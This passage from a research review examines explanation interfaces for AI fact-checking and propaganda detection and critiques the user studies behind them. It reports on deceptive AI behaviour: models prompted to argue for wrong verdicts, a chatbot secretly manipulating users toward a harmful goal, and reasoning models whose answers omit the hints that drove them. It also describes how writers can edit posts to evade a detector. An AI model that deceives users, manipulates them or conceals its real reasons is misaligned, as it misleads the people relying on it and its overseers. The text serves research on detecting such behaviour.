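The agreement rates point the same way. If R is again the share of correct verdicts that users follow and W the share of wrong ones, agreement is 0.75R + 0.25W. Suppose the heatmaps had worked perfectly and users had rejected every wrong verdict, so that W = 0. An agreement rate of 0.51 then gives R = 0.68, which means that users still failed to follow about a third of the correct verdicts. For the other groups, with agreement near 0.70, R = 0.68 would require W = 0.76. Catching errors could therefore explain the whole drop only if people without heatmaps followed wrong verdicts more often than right ones, which seems unlikely. (These sums are approximate,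 because participants chose which stories to share or report, and the assistant may not have been right on exactly 75% of those.)

Some of the drop in agreement may come from participants who never looked at the assistant's verdict. The verdict stayed hidden until a participant clicked on it, and the researchers counted agreement only when the participant had opened the verdict and followed it, so ignoring the assistant lowered the agreement rate as much as rejecting its advice. Heatmap users clicked on the assistant less often than people who had every explanation.

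A better argument for the researchers' reading is that a detector that reaches 75% by matching keywords may do much worse on next year's stories, so a user who notices the keywords has a reason for caution that the accuracy figure doesn't capture. To support this, the researchers would need to show that heatmap users rejected wrong verdicts more often than right ones, or that they shared more true stories. But they compared the quality of shared stories only for people with no AI, the bare verdict or all the explanations. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2021) are a bit more careful in the abstract of the final version, published under the same title, where they describe participants as adjusting their trust to their *perceptions* of the model's limitations.

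Trust also moved around during the session. In a companion workshop paper, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Evolution Over Time in Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, asked 160 participants to estimate the assistant's accuracy at three points. The most common pattern, in 36.3% of participants, was an estimate that rose and then fell, and most of the heatmap group followed it. An experiment that stopped two-thirds of the way through might have concluded that heatmaps raise trust. (This paper puts the assistant's accuracy at 66.6%, although one error after every three correct verdicts works out at 75%.)

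### The same scores drawn in three ways

Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, showed 180 people 12 political headlines, half of them true, each with an automated fact-checker's verdict. Thirty people saw only the verdict. Five other groups of 30 also saw one of five types of explanation. Three types scored the headline's words, in the style of LIME, SHAP or attention. The other two showed social media comments or excerpts from news articles.

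The explanations were mock-ups. Lim and Perrault gave the words the same scores in all three word displays, so that only the visual design differed. The LIME and SHAP versions showed whether each word pushed toward "true" or "false", while the attention version used lighter or darker shades of one colour.

Participants rated each headline on a four-point scale from "false" to "true", and the researchers converted the ratings into an agreement score from 1 to 4. The SHAP group averaged 3.49 and the verdict-only group 3.24, a significant difference of about half a standard deviation. The attention group averaged 3.21, so the shading did not increase agreement. Lim and Perrault suggest that the SHAP and LIME displays were more convincing because they showed the direction of each word's influence. No model had produced the word-importance scores, so the explanations were plausible but not faithful,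 in Sun's terms. The extra agreement came from how the explanations looked and how sensible the emphasised words seemed.

The attention group also agreed less with the verdict on true headlines than on false ones. One possible reason is that dark shading makes a word look suspect, which fits a verdict of "false" better than a verdict of "true". One participant complained that the shading "did not highlight some important keywords", which suggests the misreading described above, where people think highlights mark what matters in the claim.

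Lim and Perrault calculated agreement with the fact-checker by comparing each rating with whether the headline was actually true. This measures agreement only if the fact-checker was always right, so its verdicts were almost certainly all correct. A higher agreement score therefore also means a more accurate judgment, and the experiment can't show whether SHAP-style arrows would have led people to accept a wrong verdict just as readily.

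Lim and Perrault's second finding was that agreement scores varied less from person to person with LIME (standard deviation 0.39) and SHAP (0.44) than with the bare verdict (0.57). They treat the narrower spread as a sign that people relied on the explanations, and call it a clear benefit. It is a benefit when the verdict is right, but if the verdict had been wrong, the same reliance could have made people more uniformly wrong. Some of the narrowing in the SHAP group may also come from the scale, because scores can't go above 4 and the group's average was already close to that.

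The explanations had no clear effect on people's willingness to share headlines. The groups' averages ranged from 2.04 to 2.29 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the differences could easily be chance. There was also no clear difference between the explanations' effects on sharing true and false headlines (p = 0.25). Lim and Perrault point out that people share for social reasons, which word scores do little to address.

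These studies mostly compared displays of the same type. A difference in results between word scores and news excerpts could come from how the information is displayed or from the information itself. The same problem affects Schmitt and colleagues' comparison of highlights with written reasons.

### Highlights that name a manipulation technique

Other tools highlight a phrase and name the persuasion technique in it, such as "loaded language", meaning words chosen for their emotional force. In "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting", the tool might shade "childish shouting" and attach that label. Readers can check the label without knowing anything about the model, by asking whether a neutral writer would have used those words. But the label doesn't show whether the lawmaker shouted. Yu, Da San Martino and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* that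 propaganda often works by selecting facts and appealing to emotion, without objective errors.

Detecting techniques is hard. Yu and colleagues trained a model to sort sentences into 18 techniques. Only about a third of the sentences it labelled as loaded language contained it, and the model found a fifth of all the sentences that did. It found none of the 11 red herrings, which are irrelevant points that distract the reader. Later tools cover more techniques but still make many errors. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a classifier for 23 techniques in nine languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found, is 41.8 out of 100 overall and 23.7 when every technique counts equally. Users can hide low-confidence highlights with a slider.

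Language models now supply the names and reasons in many of these tools. Kimmeth, Roy and Sharma (2026), in *Propasafe-Hybrid*, describe one that works as follows:

1. A small classifier on the user's own machine gives every sentence a probability of being propaganda.
2. Sentences from 0.50 to 0.75 turn yellow, and those above 0.75 turn red.
3. The tool sends only the coloured sentences, usually 13–20% of an article, to a language model.
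4. The language model picks a technique from a fixed list of 17 and writes a short explanation.

One model flags the sentence and a separate language model writes the explanation, so the explanation can't describe why the sentence turned red. If the language model finds no technique, the sentence stays red and the reader gets no explanation. A user would probably take a red sentence without a label as a weaker warning, but might equally take the colour at face value. Kimmeth and colleagues plan a user study.

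*Check News in One Click* (Solopova, Herman and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool in seven languages that explains the manipulative wording in pro-Kremlin propaganda. The study combined an analysis of what users submitted with a questionnaire. *Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical* (Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues, 2024) tests ClarifAI, which uses a language model to detect and explain propaganda in news articles. In an online experiment, the tool encouraged people to read more critically.

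In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), including some of the same researchers, tested whether this effect lasts after people stop using the tool. They divided 506 people into five groups. One group had no help, and one read an overview of 14 propaganda techniques. The other three used a browser extension that highlighted the techniques in an article and added explanations, background facts or both. While using the extension, these three groups scored higher than the group without help on a questionnaire about how critically they were thinking. They lost this advantage when they read another article without the extension, and they had not regained it a week later.

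The tool also made people feel more aware of propaganda without making them better at identifying propagandistic statements, so measuring only the feeling would have overstated its benefit. The positive result during use is less certain because the tool groups read a different article from the comparison groups. Every tool group had highlights plus something else, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the highlights. The group with explanations and the group with background facts didn't differ significantly.

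*Enhancing Media Literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result with slanted wording. In the first experiment, 470 people judged 23 sentences for bias. Some saw yellow highlights on the sentences that media experts had called biased, some saw highlights from an AI classifier, and some saw none. Everyone then judged 23 new sentences without highlights. People trained on the experts' highlights did better than people who had seen none, while those trained on the AI's highlights were only marginally ahead (p = 0.077). The researchers scored the answers against the experts' labels, which gave the group trained on those labels some advantage, and the experts agreed with one another only moderately.

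The second experiment, with 846 people, is more useful to designers because it compared kinds of highlight. People first read articles on a gun trial with different markings, then marked the biased passages in a plain article about the James Webb telescope. Underlining specific biased phrases during training helped most. Shading whole sentences helped only if the phrases weren't also underlined, and marking words typical of the political left or right made people slightly worse at finding biased passages. But the political markings were the only kind that helped people choose the more biased of two articles during training (70.8% correct against 62.7%). Precise highlights seem to teach people to spot biased wording, but not to judge the bias of a whole article.

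Practice may explain part of the difference between the two teams' results. In Spinde and colleagues' first experiment, people rated 23 sentences and then took a test of the same kind, whereas Hoferer and colleagues let people use a tool on one article. But practice at the tested task can't explain all of the difference, because the underlined phrases still helped in Spinde and colleagues' second experiment, where people trained by comparing two articles and then marked passages in another. Both teams' findings concern wording, and neither team tested whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones. A reader who has learned to distrust emotional language could easily start doubting true stories about upsetting events.

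The largest effect comes from conversations with a chatbot. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a language model that secretly had a harmful goal.

Some participants only talked with a chatbot, while others also had an interface called DISARM that labelled manipulative messages as they arrived. Users could open a label to see the wording highlighted, the tactic named and the hidden motive explained. People's beliefs moved 15.30 points toward the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.30 points with it, a 78% reduction.

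Besides highlighting, DISARM interrupted the conversation with a notice that people could not skip, and that notice may have caused much of the effect. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so distrust was always the right response, just as agreement was always right in Lim and Perrault's experiment. Adding an honest chatbot that DISARM sometimes flagged by mistake would show whether people could tell manipulation from honesty or had simply become more suspicious.

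In twelve earlier interviews, participants noticed short labels directly under a message but mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic used so far. One participant had felt that the chatbot was pushing but hadn't known how until they read the label. Participants had little interest in the explanations when the manipulation was obvious, so Smith and colleagues made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

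Language models also have political leanings, which can affect which side's phrases they mark as manipulative. In the qualitative study *Biased by design*, Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues (2025) interviewed users about this bias. They recommend that tools make people aware of it, let them choose among settings and introduce opposing perspectives gradually.

### Writing around the detector

Writers can also use word scores to decide what to change. In the example above, a writer who sees that "shocking" and "cure" raised the score can delete "shocking" to lower it from 0.90 to 0.60. Replacing "cure" with a word the detector ignores lowers it to 0.50, though the claim is just as false.

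Two participants in Lim and Perrault's experiment worried, without being prompted, that people could use word scores to write posts that escape detection. One said that "text analysis can be gamed". Lim and Perrault therefore suggest that platforms show word scores only to their own engineers and fact-checkers, and give the public written explanations or examples from other sources. They cite Twitter, which for the same reason declined to publish the signals it used to detect bots. They didn't test whether people who see the scores actually write posts that escape detection.

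Hiding the highlights would probably slow such writers down rather than stop them. LIME needs only the detector's output, so anyone who can submit many versions of a post and see the scores can calculate the highlights themselves. To stop them, a platform would also have to limit the number of checks or withhold the exact score.

How much the gaming matters depends on what the tool measures. If a writer removes loaded language to avoid a technique highlighter, the post may be just as false, but it becomes less manipulative, which is part of the tool's purpose. The same edit defeats a detector that judges truth by word choice. Tools such as Aletheia, which compare a claim with web pages they retrieve, are harder to fool this way because rewording the claim doesn't change what those pages report.

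## Written explanations of a verdict

A written explanation puts the argument for a verdict into sentences, so readers don't have to guess why a highlighted word counted against a post. But a language model can argue just as fluently for almost any verdict, including a wrong one.

### How a model writes its reasons

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and picks one. The verdict and the explanation both come out of this process, so their order matters. Let x be the claim and any documents the tool has retrieved, ŷ the verdict and z the explanation, and read "~" as "drawn from". Sun sets out two basic orders:

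verdict first: ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ)

explanation first: z ~ p(z | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, z)

If a model gives its verdict first, its explanation only has to sound plausible after the word "false". It doesn't have to match what led the model to that verdict. If the model writes the explanation first, the explanation becomes part of the input for the verdict and can change it, although the model might have given the same verdict anyway.

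Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, put the verdict first to get arguments for both sides. They gave GPT-3, a model now long outdated, a news headline followed by either "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and had it finish the sentence. One false headline reported that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The model completed the "FALSE" prompt by writing that the organisation hadn't mentioned any such event, and the "TRUE" prompt by writing that the organisation had announced a nationwide bus tour for a campaign with a different name.

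Newer tools can show users three kinds of text that look much alike on screen. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and often runs to thousands of tokens. A summary condenses that trace, and a separate model may write it. A post-hoc explanation justifies an answer already given. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the traces.

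In their own experiment, each text was edited or written by a different model from the one that gave the answer. DeepSeek R1 solved the problems and wrote the traces, and GPT-4o-mini cut each trace to under 250 words. DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations after seeing only the question and R1's answer, so its text could not describe how R1 had reached that answer.

### Whether the reasons match the computation

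Researchers can't directly observe a model's reasons, so they test whether its explanations are faithful by changing the input and checking whether the explanation mentions the change. A common test adds a misleading hint, such as a note saying that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint caused the answer, and a faithful explanation would mention it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues showed that models often follow such hints but give other reasons for their answers. Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length, and later papers summarise their result differently. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the models' explanations acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, while Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites rates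 as low as 25% for some hints.

Young then looked at the trace and the visible answer separately. He gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 exam questions with misleading hints and collected the 10,506 responses in which the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Where the hint came up | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| In the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the trace only | 55.4% |
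| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A user who read only the answer would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of these cases. After mentioning the hint in the trace, Qwen3.5-27B left it out of the answer 19.6% of the time, and Step-3.5-Flash did so 94.7% of the time. When models followed a professor's opinion, 58.8% of the responses mentioned it in both the trace and the answer, but when they followed a leaked answer key or similar improper information, 62.7% mentioned it only in the trace.

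These percentages are rough. Young searched for keywords, and some of them, such as "source" and "pattern", could appear in a response without any admission that the hint mattered. He also counted every response that gave the hinted wrong answer, even if the model might have made the same mistake without the hint. The questions came from exams and weren't news claims, but something similar could happen when someone asks a chatbot whether a post is true and adds that they are fairly sure it is. The chatbot could agree and list reasons that don't mention the person's opinion.

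Another way to test a trace is to cut it short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that text. Some models keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work in which traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task. *Lie to Me* also cites an experiment in which reasoning models were much more faithful than others, though it used only one type of hint. For fact-checking, this suggests that a trace that combines several documents deserves more confidence than one for a claim the model could have judged from memory.

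Sun trained models to do well on one measure of faithfulness and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. In another chapter of the same thesis, Sun tried to make written explanations more faithful by first finding which input words influenced the verdict, then feeding those words into the model as it wrote. To test this, Sun inserted a word into the input and, if the verdict changed, checked whether the explanation mentioned the word. The explanations improved on that test.

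A reader judging a single claim mostly needs the facts in the explanation to be true and relevant. The explanation that traced the windmill claim to a shortened quotation would be just as helpful if the model had found the quotation after reaching its verdict. Faithfulness matters more when people decide whether to trust the tool next time. If the model relied on the outlet's name but its explanation cites statistics, readers will expect it to do equally well on an outlet it has never encountered.

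The text itself gives readers little help in telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people who saw responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with faithful ones. In their own experiment, participants found post-hoc explanations the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83.0% of responses), although a different model had written them. They found the real reasoning traces the least helpful (56.5%).

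### Free text compared with highlights

Schmitt and colleagues compared highlights with written reasons. They highlighted claims worth checking in yellow and emotional language in cyan. They also rated the article's readability as easy, medium or hard, because they expected reliable sources to use more complex language. People wrote the free-text reasons from the Snopes material to imitate the output of an ideal system.

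Participants found both free text and highlights more useful and easier to understand than the bare rating. Free text scored 6.3 on average for usefulness and highlights 6.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two didn't differ significantly in clarity either. In open comments, 20.3% of those who saw only the rating asked, unprompted, how the AI had arrived at it, compared with 10.0% of those with highlights and 8.3% of those with free text.

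The effect on accuracy is much less clear. Accuracy was already fairly high with the bare rating. Free text gave the highest median for both crowdworkers and journalists, but individual scores ranged more widely. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that free text left more room for interpretation. This is a bit surprising because the reasons came from a professional fact-check, so anyone who read and believed them should usually have reached the right answer. Some participants may have skimmed the text or doubted it.

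The paper's conclusions about accuracy also conflict. At the end of the results, Schmitt and colleagues write that explanations contributed to higher performance in detecting false information. In the discussion, they write that explanations "do not necessarily lead to better human-AI performance" and can sometimes encourage overreliance. The abstract contains both views. The more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better, since the only accuracy result is a box plot without a significance test. But the paper doesn't directly support the warning about overreliance either, because it doesn't separate cases where the AI's rating was right from cases where it was wrong.

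The human-written text also makes this something of a best case. A real model would sometimes invent a fact or defend a wrong rating, and this experiment can't show how readers would react to those errors.

### When the explanation defends a wrong verdict

Si and colleagues used text from a model, GPT-3.5, and reported results separately for when the model was right and when it was wrong. Their claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written using Wikipedia and meant to fool others. For each claim, the model received the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, then wrote a short paragraph on whether the claim was true. Giving the model the Wikipedia paragraphs raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 59.5% to 78%.

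The 80 participants formed five groups of 16. One group had no help, one read the explanation, one read the search passages, one read both the passages and the explanation, and one read arguments for and against the claim. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly, split by whether the model's ordinary explanation had the right verdict.

| What people saw | Model right about the claim | Model wrong about the claim |
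|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Search passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and search passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people with the explanation judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 73% for people with the passages. Those with the explanation were much faster, taking 1.01 minutes per claim rather than 2.53. But they took about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed the errors.

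People who caught an error most often did so by noticing that the explanation contradicted itself (40.7% of such cases). One claim stated that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The explanation called this false, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Explanations of uncertainty, like those Warren and colleagues tested, are partly meant to show readers such conflicts. A model that writes better than GPT-3.5 would produce fewer contradictions for readers to notice.

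People who read both the explanation and the search passages took 2.7 minutes per claim and judged only 43% of claims correctly when the model was wrong. That was not significantly better than with the explanation alone, and it was lower than the 54% accuracy of people who had only the passages. The explanation seems to have led some readers away from what they would have concluded from the passages.

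If these rates held for other models, people would judge claims more accurately with the explanation than with the passages once the model was right more than about 70% of the time. That is a big assumption, and the figures in the right-hand column are imprecise because each participant saw only four or five wrong explanations.

Unlike Si and colleagues, Danry and colleagues included a group that saw a verdict without reasons. They recruited 1,192 people in the United States, about half of whom judged trivia. The published paper, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), covers the 589 who judged news headlines. Each of them rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could then change the rating. About half of the feedback was wrong, and the researchers call this half deceptive because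 they had instructed the model to argue for the wrong side. The feedback was only a label for 289 people and included an explanation for the other 300.

| Estimated effect on belief (five-point scale) | False headline, AI calls it true | True headline, AI calls it false |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The analysis marked each piece of feedback as honest or deceptive, so the effect of a wrong label is probably measured against a correct label rather than no feedback. In both columns, the label accounts for about 70% of the total effect and the explanation for about 30%. People followed a wrong verdict even without reasons, and followed it noticeably more when it came with reasons (p = 0.009 for false headlines and p = 0.0001 for true ones). This is better evidence than Si and colleagues' that the written argument itself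 increases overreliance.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones, though they had not planned this comparison in advance. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible, as with fake news in general. A simpler possibility is that many people started out roughly right, which left wrong feedback more room to change their ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4.5 can move up by only half a point after an honest explanation, but down by 3.5 points after a deceptive one.

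Danry and colleagues sorted explanations by whether the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. An explanation that cites a bus tour for another campaign, for example, is logically invalid because the tour wouldn't show that anyone had announced "Abort-a-Palooza". Among the deceptive explanations, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was logically invalid (p = 0.02). (The word "increase" appears in one sentence of the 2024 version, but the negative coefficient and the section's heading show that it was a decrease.) The researchers conclude that teaching people to spot invalid arguments could protect them.

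The result for true headlines makes this less convincing. If readers recognized that the arguments against a true headline were invalid, they should have believed the headline more. The estimate was in the opposite direction (−0.31), though this could be chance (p = 0.13). The set contained only 28 headlines, so the comparison of valid with invalid arguments relies on a few texts about different topics, and some topics may have been harder to believe.

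People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting wrong feedback. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed the headline slightly more after a deceptive explanation (0.18 points, p = 0.02). This may be overconfidence, since the study measured only what people thought they knew.

### Explanations that argue both sides

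An argument for one side can persuade people too easily, and one remedy is to show them an argument for the other side as well. Si and colleagues call this a contrastive explanation. They asked GPT-3.5 separately why each claim was true and why it was false, and showed people the two answers side by side. When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people who saw both arguments judged 56% of claims correctly, compared with 35% for people who saw only the one-sided explanation (p = 0.009). When the one-sided explanation was right, people who saw both arguments were less accurate, at 73% compared with 87% (p = 0.008).

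In 41.8% of their comments, participants compared which side seemed stronger. In another 26.9%, both sides supported the same answer because the model couldn't make a case for the wrong one. Such failures could be informative. For example, one true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. To refute it, the model cited proposals for future missions as proof of several visits, and Neptune's 14 moons as evidence against "more than 13". A careful reader could spot these errors without knowing any astronomy.

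Other pairs of arguments gave readers no evidence for choosing between them. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. The argument for the claim repeated that he ranked third, and the argument against it ranked him fifth. Both sounded equally sure, so only readers who knew the answer or looked it up could tell which was right.

Palod and colleagues tested a similar idea, which they call a dual explanation, on a task other than fact-checking. Participants judged an AI's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Most of them found the problems too hard to solve themselves. For each explanation, the researchers gave a model the problem and the AI's answer, and asked it for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. Participants saw the problem, the answer and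 both sets of reasons.

Five groups of 25 people each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgment.

| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Answer and post-hoc explanation for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
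| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Answer and dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations persuade people to accept right and wrong answers alike, and that only the dual explanation helps people tell them apart. Their figures support a weaker claim. The post-hoc explanation did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the trace did not change acceptance of wrong answers, and it helped people tell right from wrong answers as well as the dual explanation did. The summary, like the dual explanation, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. People did accept the fewest wrong answers with the dual explanation.

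The gain was also small. People who saw the dual explanation accepted right answers 7.3 percentage points more often and wrong answers 7.3 points less often than people who saw only the answer, and their accuracy was 6.6 points higher. The main text contains no significance tests. If the roughly 200 judgments per group are treated as independent, the 6.6-point difference has a p-value of about 0.18. The advantage over the one-sided explanation was only 2.1 points.

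The example in Palod and colleagues' paper helps explain why the second set of reasons might work. The AI had solved an integral correctly, and the reasons against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong, without finding one in the solution. A reader may sense that these objections are only hypothetical. But the objections may also have unsettled people who were right to begin with. Participants who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with the dual one, though those groups were probably tiny.

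Two-sided and one-sided explanations compared similarly in the two experiments, despite the different tasks. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the share of correct verdicts that people followed (R) fell from 0.87 with one-sided explanations to 0.73 with two-sided ones, and the share of wrong verdicts they followed (W) fell from 0.65 to 0.44. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, R fell from 0.74 to 0.68 and W from 0.58 to 0.47. In both experiments, people agreed less with correct and wrong verdicts alike, but the drop was larger for wrong ones.

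The accuracy formula shows when this is worthwhile. For Si and colleagues' figures, the two-sided version gives higher accuracy if

(1 − a) × 0.21 > a × 0.14

which means that a, the AI's accuracy, must be below 0.60. Palod and colleagues' figures give a threshold of about 0.64. For a tool that is right 80% of the time, Si and colleagues' rates predict 77% accuracy with the one-sided explanation and 70% with the two-sided one. Palod and colleagues made the AI wrong on half of the problems, which favours the dual explanation.

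Accuracy may be the wrong target, though. A designer who considers following a wrong verdict three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one would prefer the two-sided explanation for any tool that is right less than about 82% of the time. This could be reasonable for medical claims but is less attractive for news, where many people already doubt true stories and arguments against a true claim give them more reasons to doubt it.

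The experiments differed in whether people saw the AI's verdict, which may matter more than any of these calculations. Si and colleagues' two-sided version left the verdict out, so people had to choose a side without knowing which one the model favoured, while Palod and colleagues kept it on the screen. The loss on cases the AI got right was 14 points without the verdict and 6 points with it. A fact-checking tool could show a verdict along with the best case against it, but neither experiment tested that on news claims.

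### Stronger models and harder errors

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 made many mistakes that current models don't, so users of newer tools will see fewer wrong verdicts, but they won't necessarily be better at recognising the ones that remain. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well a model's justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was correct and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the justification. They then averaged the raters' accuracy with the justification across the four groups, weighting each equally. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time judges 90% of its answers correctly, but scores 0.5 on this measure, which is no better than guessing.

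Across seven models and five sets of maths and factual exam questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower, mostly because of their wrong answers. The researchers also followed two small models through training and found a likely cause. Preference training, which rewards a model for the kind of answers people like, made the justifications for wrong answers harder to recognise as flawed. For one model, raters caught 71.7% of the hardest-to-spot errors in school arithmetic before this training and 60.2% after it.

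Most of the raters were other language models, which is a serious limitation for a claim about human readers. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 students, whose judgments of maths answers agreed moderately with the models'. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. That difference is well within chance, but it's a poor result for justifications that should have made checking easier.

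Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve the justifications. Rewriting them in a different style or wording the model's confidence more accurately didn't help raters catch more errors. For maths, it helped to compare several of the model's attempts at the same problem and point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, it helped to rewrite the justification with information from an external fact-check.

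## Evidence, sources and stated uncertainty

A tool can show users outside evidence directly, instead of adding an outside fact-check to an explanation as Zhu and colleagues did. Users can then compare the evidence with the claim and decide without relying on the AI's word, as they must for the facts in an explanation.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One question was about putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the amount on each new square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and gave the right number. Rereading the calculation wouldn't have helped much, because the error was in its starting assumption.

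### What users can check

Warren and colleagues put short passages in the same window as the verdict. Kim and colleagues listed links, as many chatbots that search the web do. Passages and links can both give readers facts that bear on the claim, but a link leads to a whole web page, and the relevant sentence could be anywhere on it.

Some tools instead show cues about people, such as source ratings and other users' reactions. A source rating describes the record of whoever made or published the claim, such as how many of a politician's earlier statements fact-checkers have rated false. Reactions include comments, likes and the ratings behind Community Notes. Lim and Perrault, for example, showed one group social media comments. These cues can be informative, but they can't verify a claim, because politicians with poor records also make true statements.

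Users may also assume that an AI based its answer on the sources it links to. One participant in the ChatGPT sessions said that a citation implied the information had come from that source, but this isn't always true. In a later experiment, Kim and colleagues took the explanations from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, so the explanations could not have been based on those links. The links were still useful, because a reader can check a fact against a good source even if the model didn't use it.

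### Ways of showing uncertainty

A tool can also show how sure the model is by giving a percentage, using a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", or describing conflicts in the evidence.

The percentage in Warren and colleagues' interface comes from a quantity called entropy:

u = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the probability of verdict y, which in the paper's appendix can be "true", "false" or "not enough information". The entropy u is higher when the model is less certain. If the model gives 0.90 to "false" and 0.05 to each of the others, u is 0.39. If it gives the three verdicts 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, u is 1.01, close to the maximum of 1.10.

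The resulting score of 31%, shown next to the verdict "False" on the windmill claim, is easy to misread as a 31% chance that the verdict is right, which would make the claim probably true. The score can't be that probability, because a model that chooses the most probable of three verdicts always gives it at least a third of the probability, and with two verdicts it gives at least half.

Hedges are easier to read but less precise. Warren and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which hedges reduced overreliance. But Kim and colleagues, summarising the wider research, report that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help.

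To name the conflict in the evidence, Warren and colleagues used a method called CLUE, from a paper that Sun includes in the same doctoral thesis. It works in two steps:

1. The method finds phrases in the claim and the two documents that agree or conflict with each other and that affect the model's certainty.
2. The language model describes how each agreement or conflict raises or lowers its certainty.

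In an example the researchers gave the model, the claim attributes a saying about pessimists and optimists to Winston Churchill. One document credits a Cardiff clergyman and the other credits Churchill. A reader who sees this conflict knows what to look up.

The windmill explanation is less helpful because it reports a conflict that exists only because the method cut a sentence in two. One document begins "No, a professor didn't say" and continues with the claim about windmills. The explanation correctly counts this sentence as evidence against the claim, but counts a fragment of it, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as agreeing with the claim. The fragment may have lowered the model's certainty, so the explanation could be faithful, but it doesn't give the reader a good reason to doubt the verdict. One participant found some of these explanations "very contradictory".

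### Evidence in the same window

Of Warren and colleagues' 208 participants, 70 read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, 69 read explanations of its verdict, and 69 saw only the verdict and the certainty score. Four of the AI's verdicts were correct and four were wrong, and two of each had a certainty score above 50%.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Verdict and score only | Everyone |
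|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was correct | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| Used it when it was incorrect | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 35.7% |
| Used it when certainty was high | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 62.6% |
| Used it when certainty was low | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% | 46.5% |
| Reported using the evidence | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Reported using the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% | 51.8% |

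The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's predictions (p = 0.16). The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. The group that saw these explanations used the fewest incorrect predictions, but also the fewest correct ones. The gap between the rates at which people used correct and incorrect predictions was 37 to 39 percentage points in every group.

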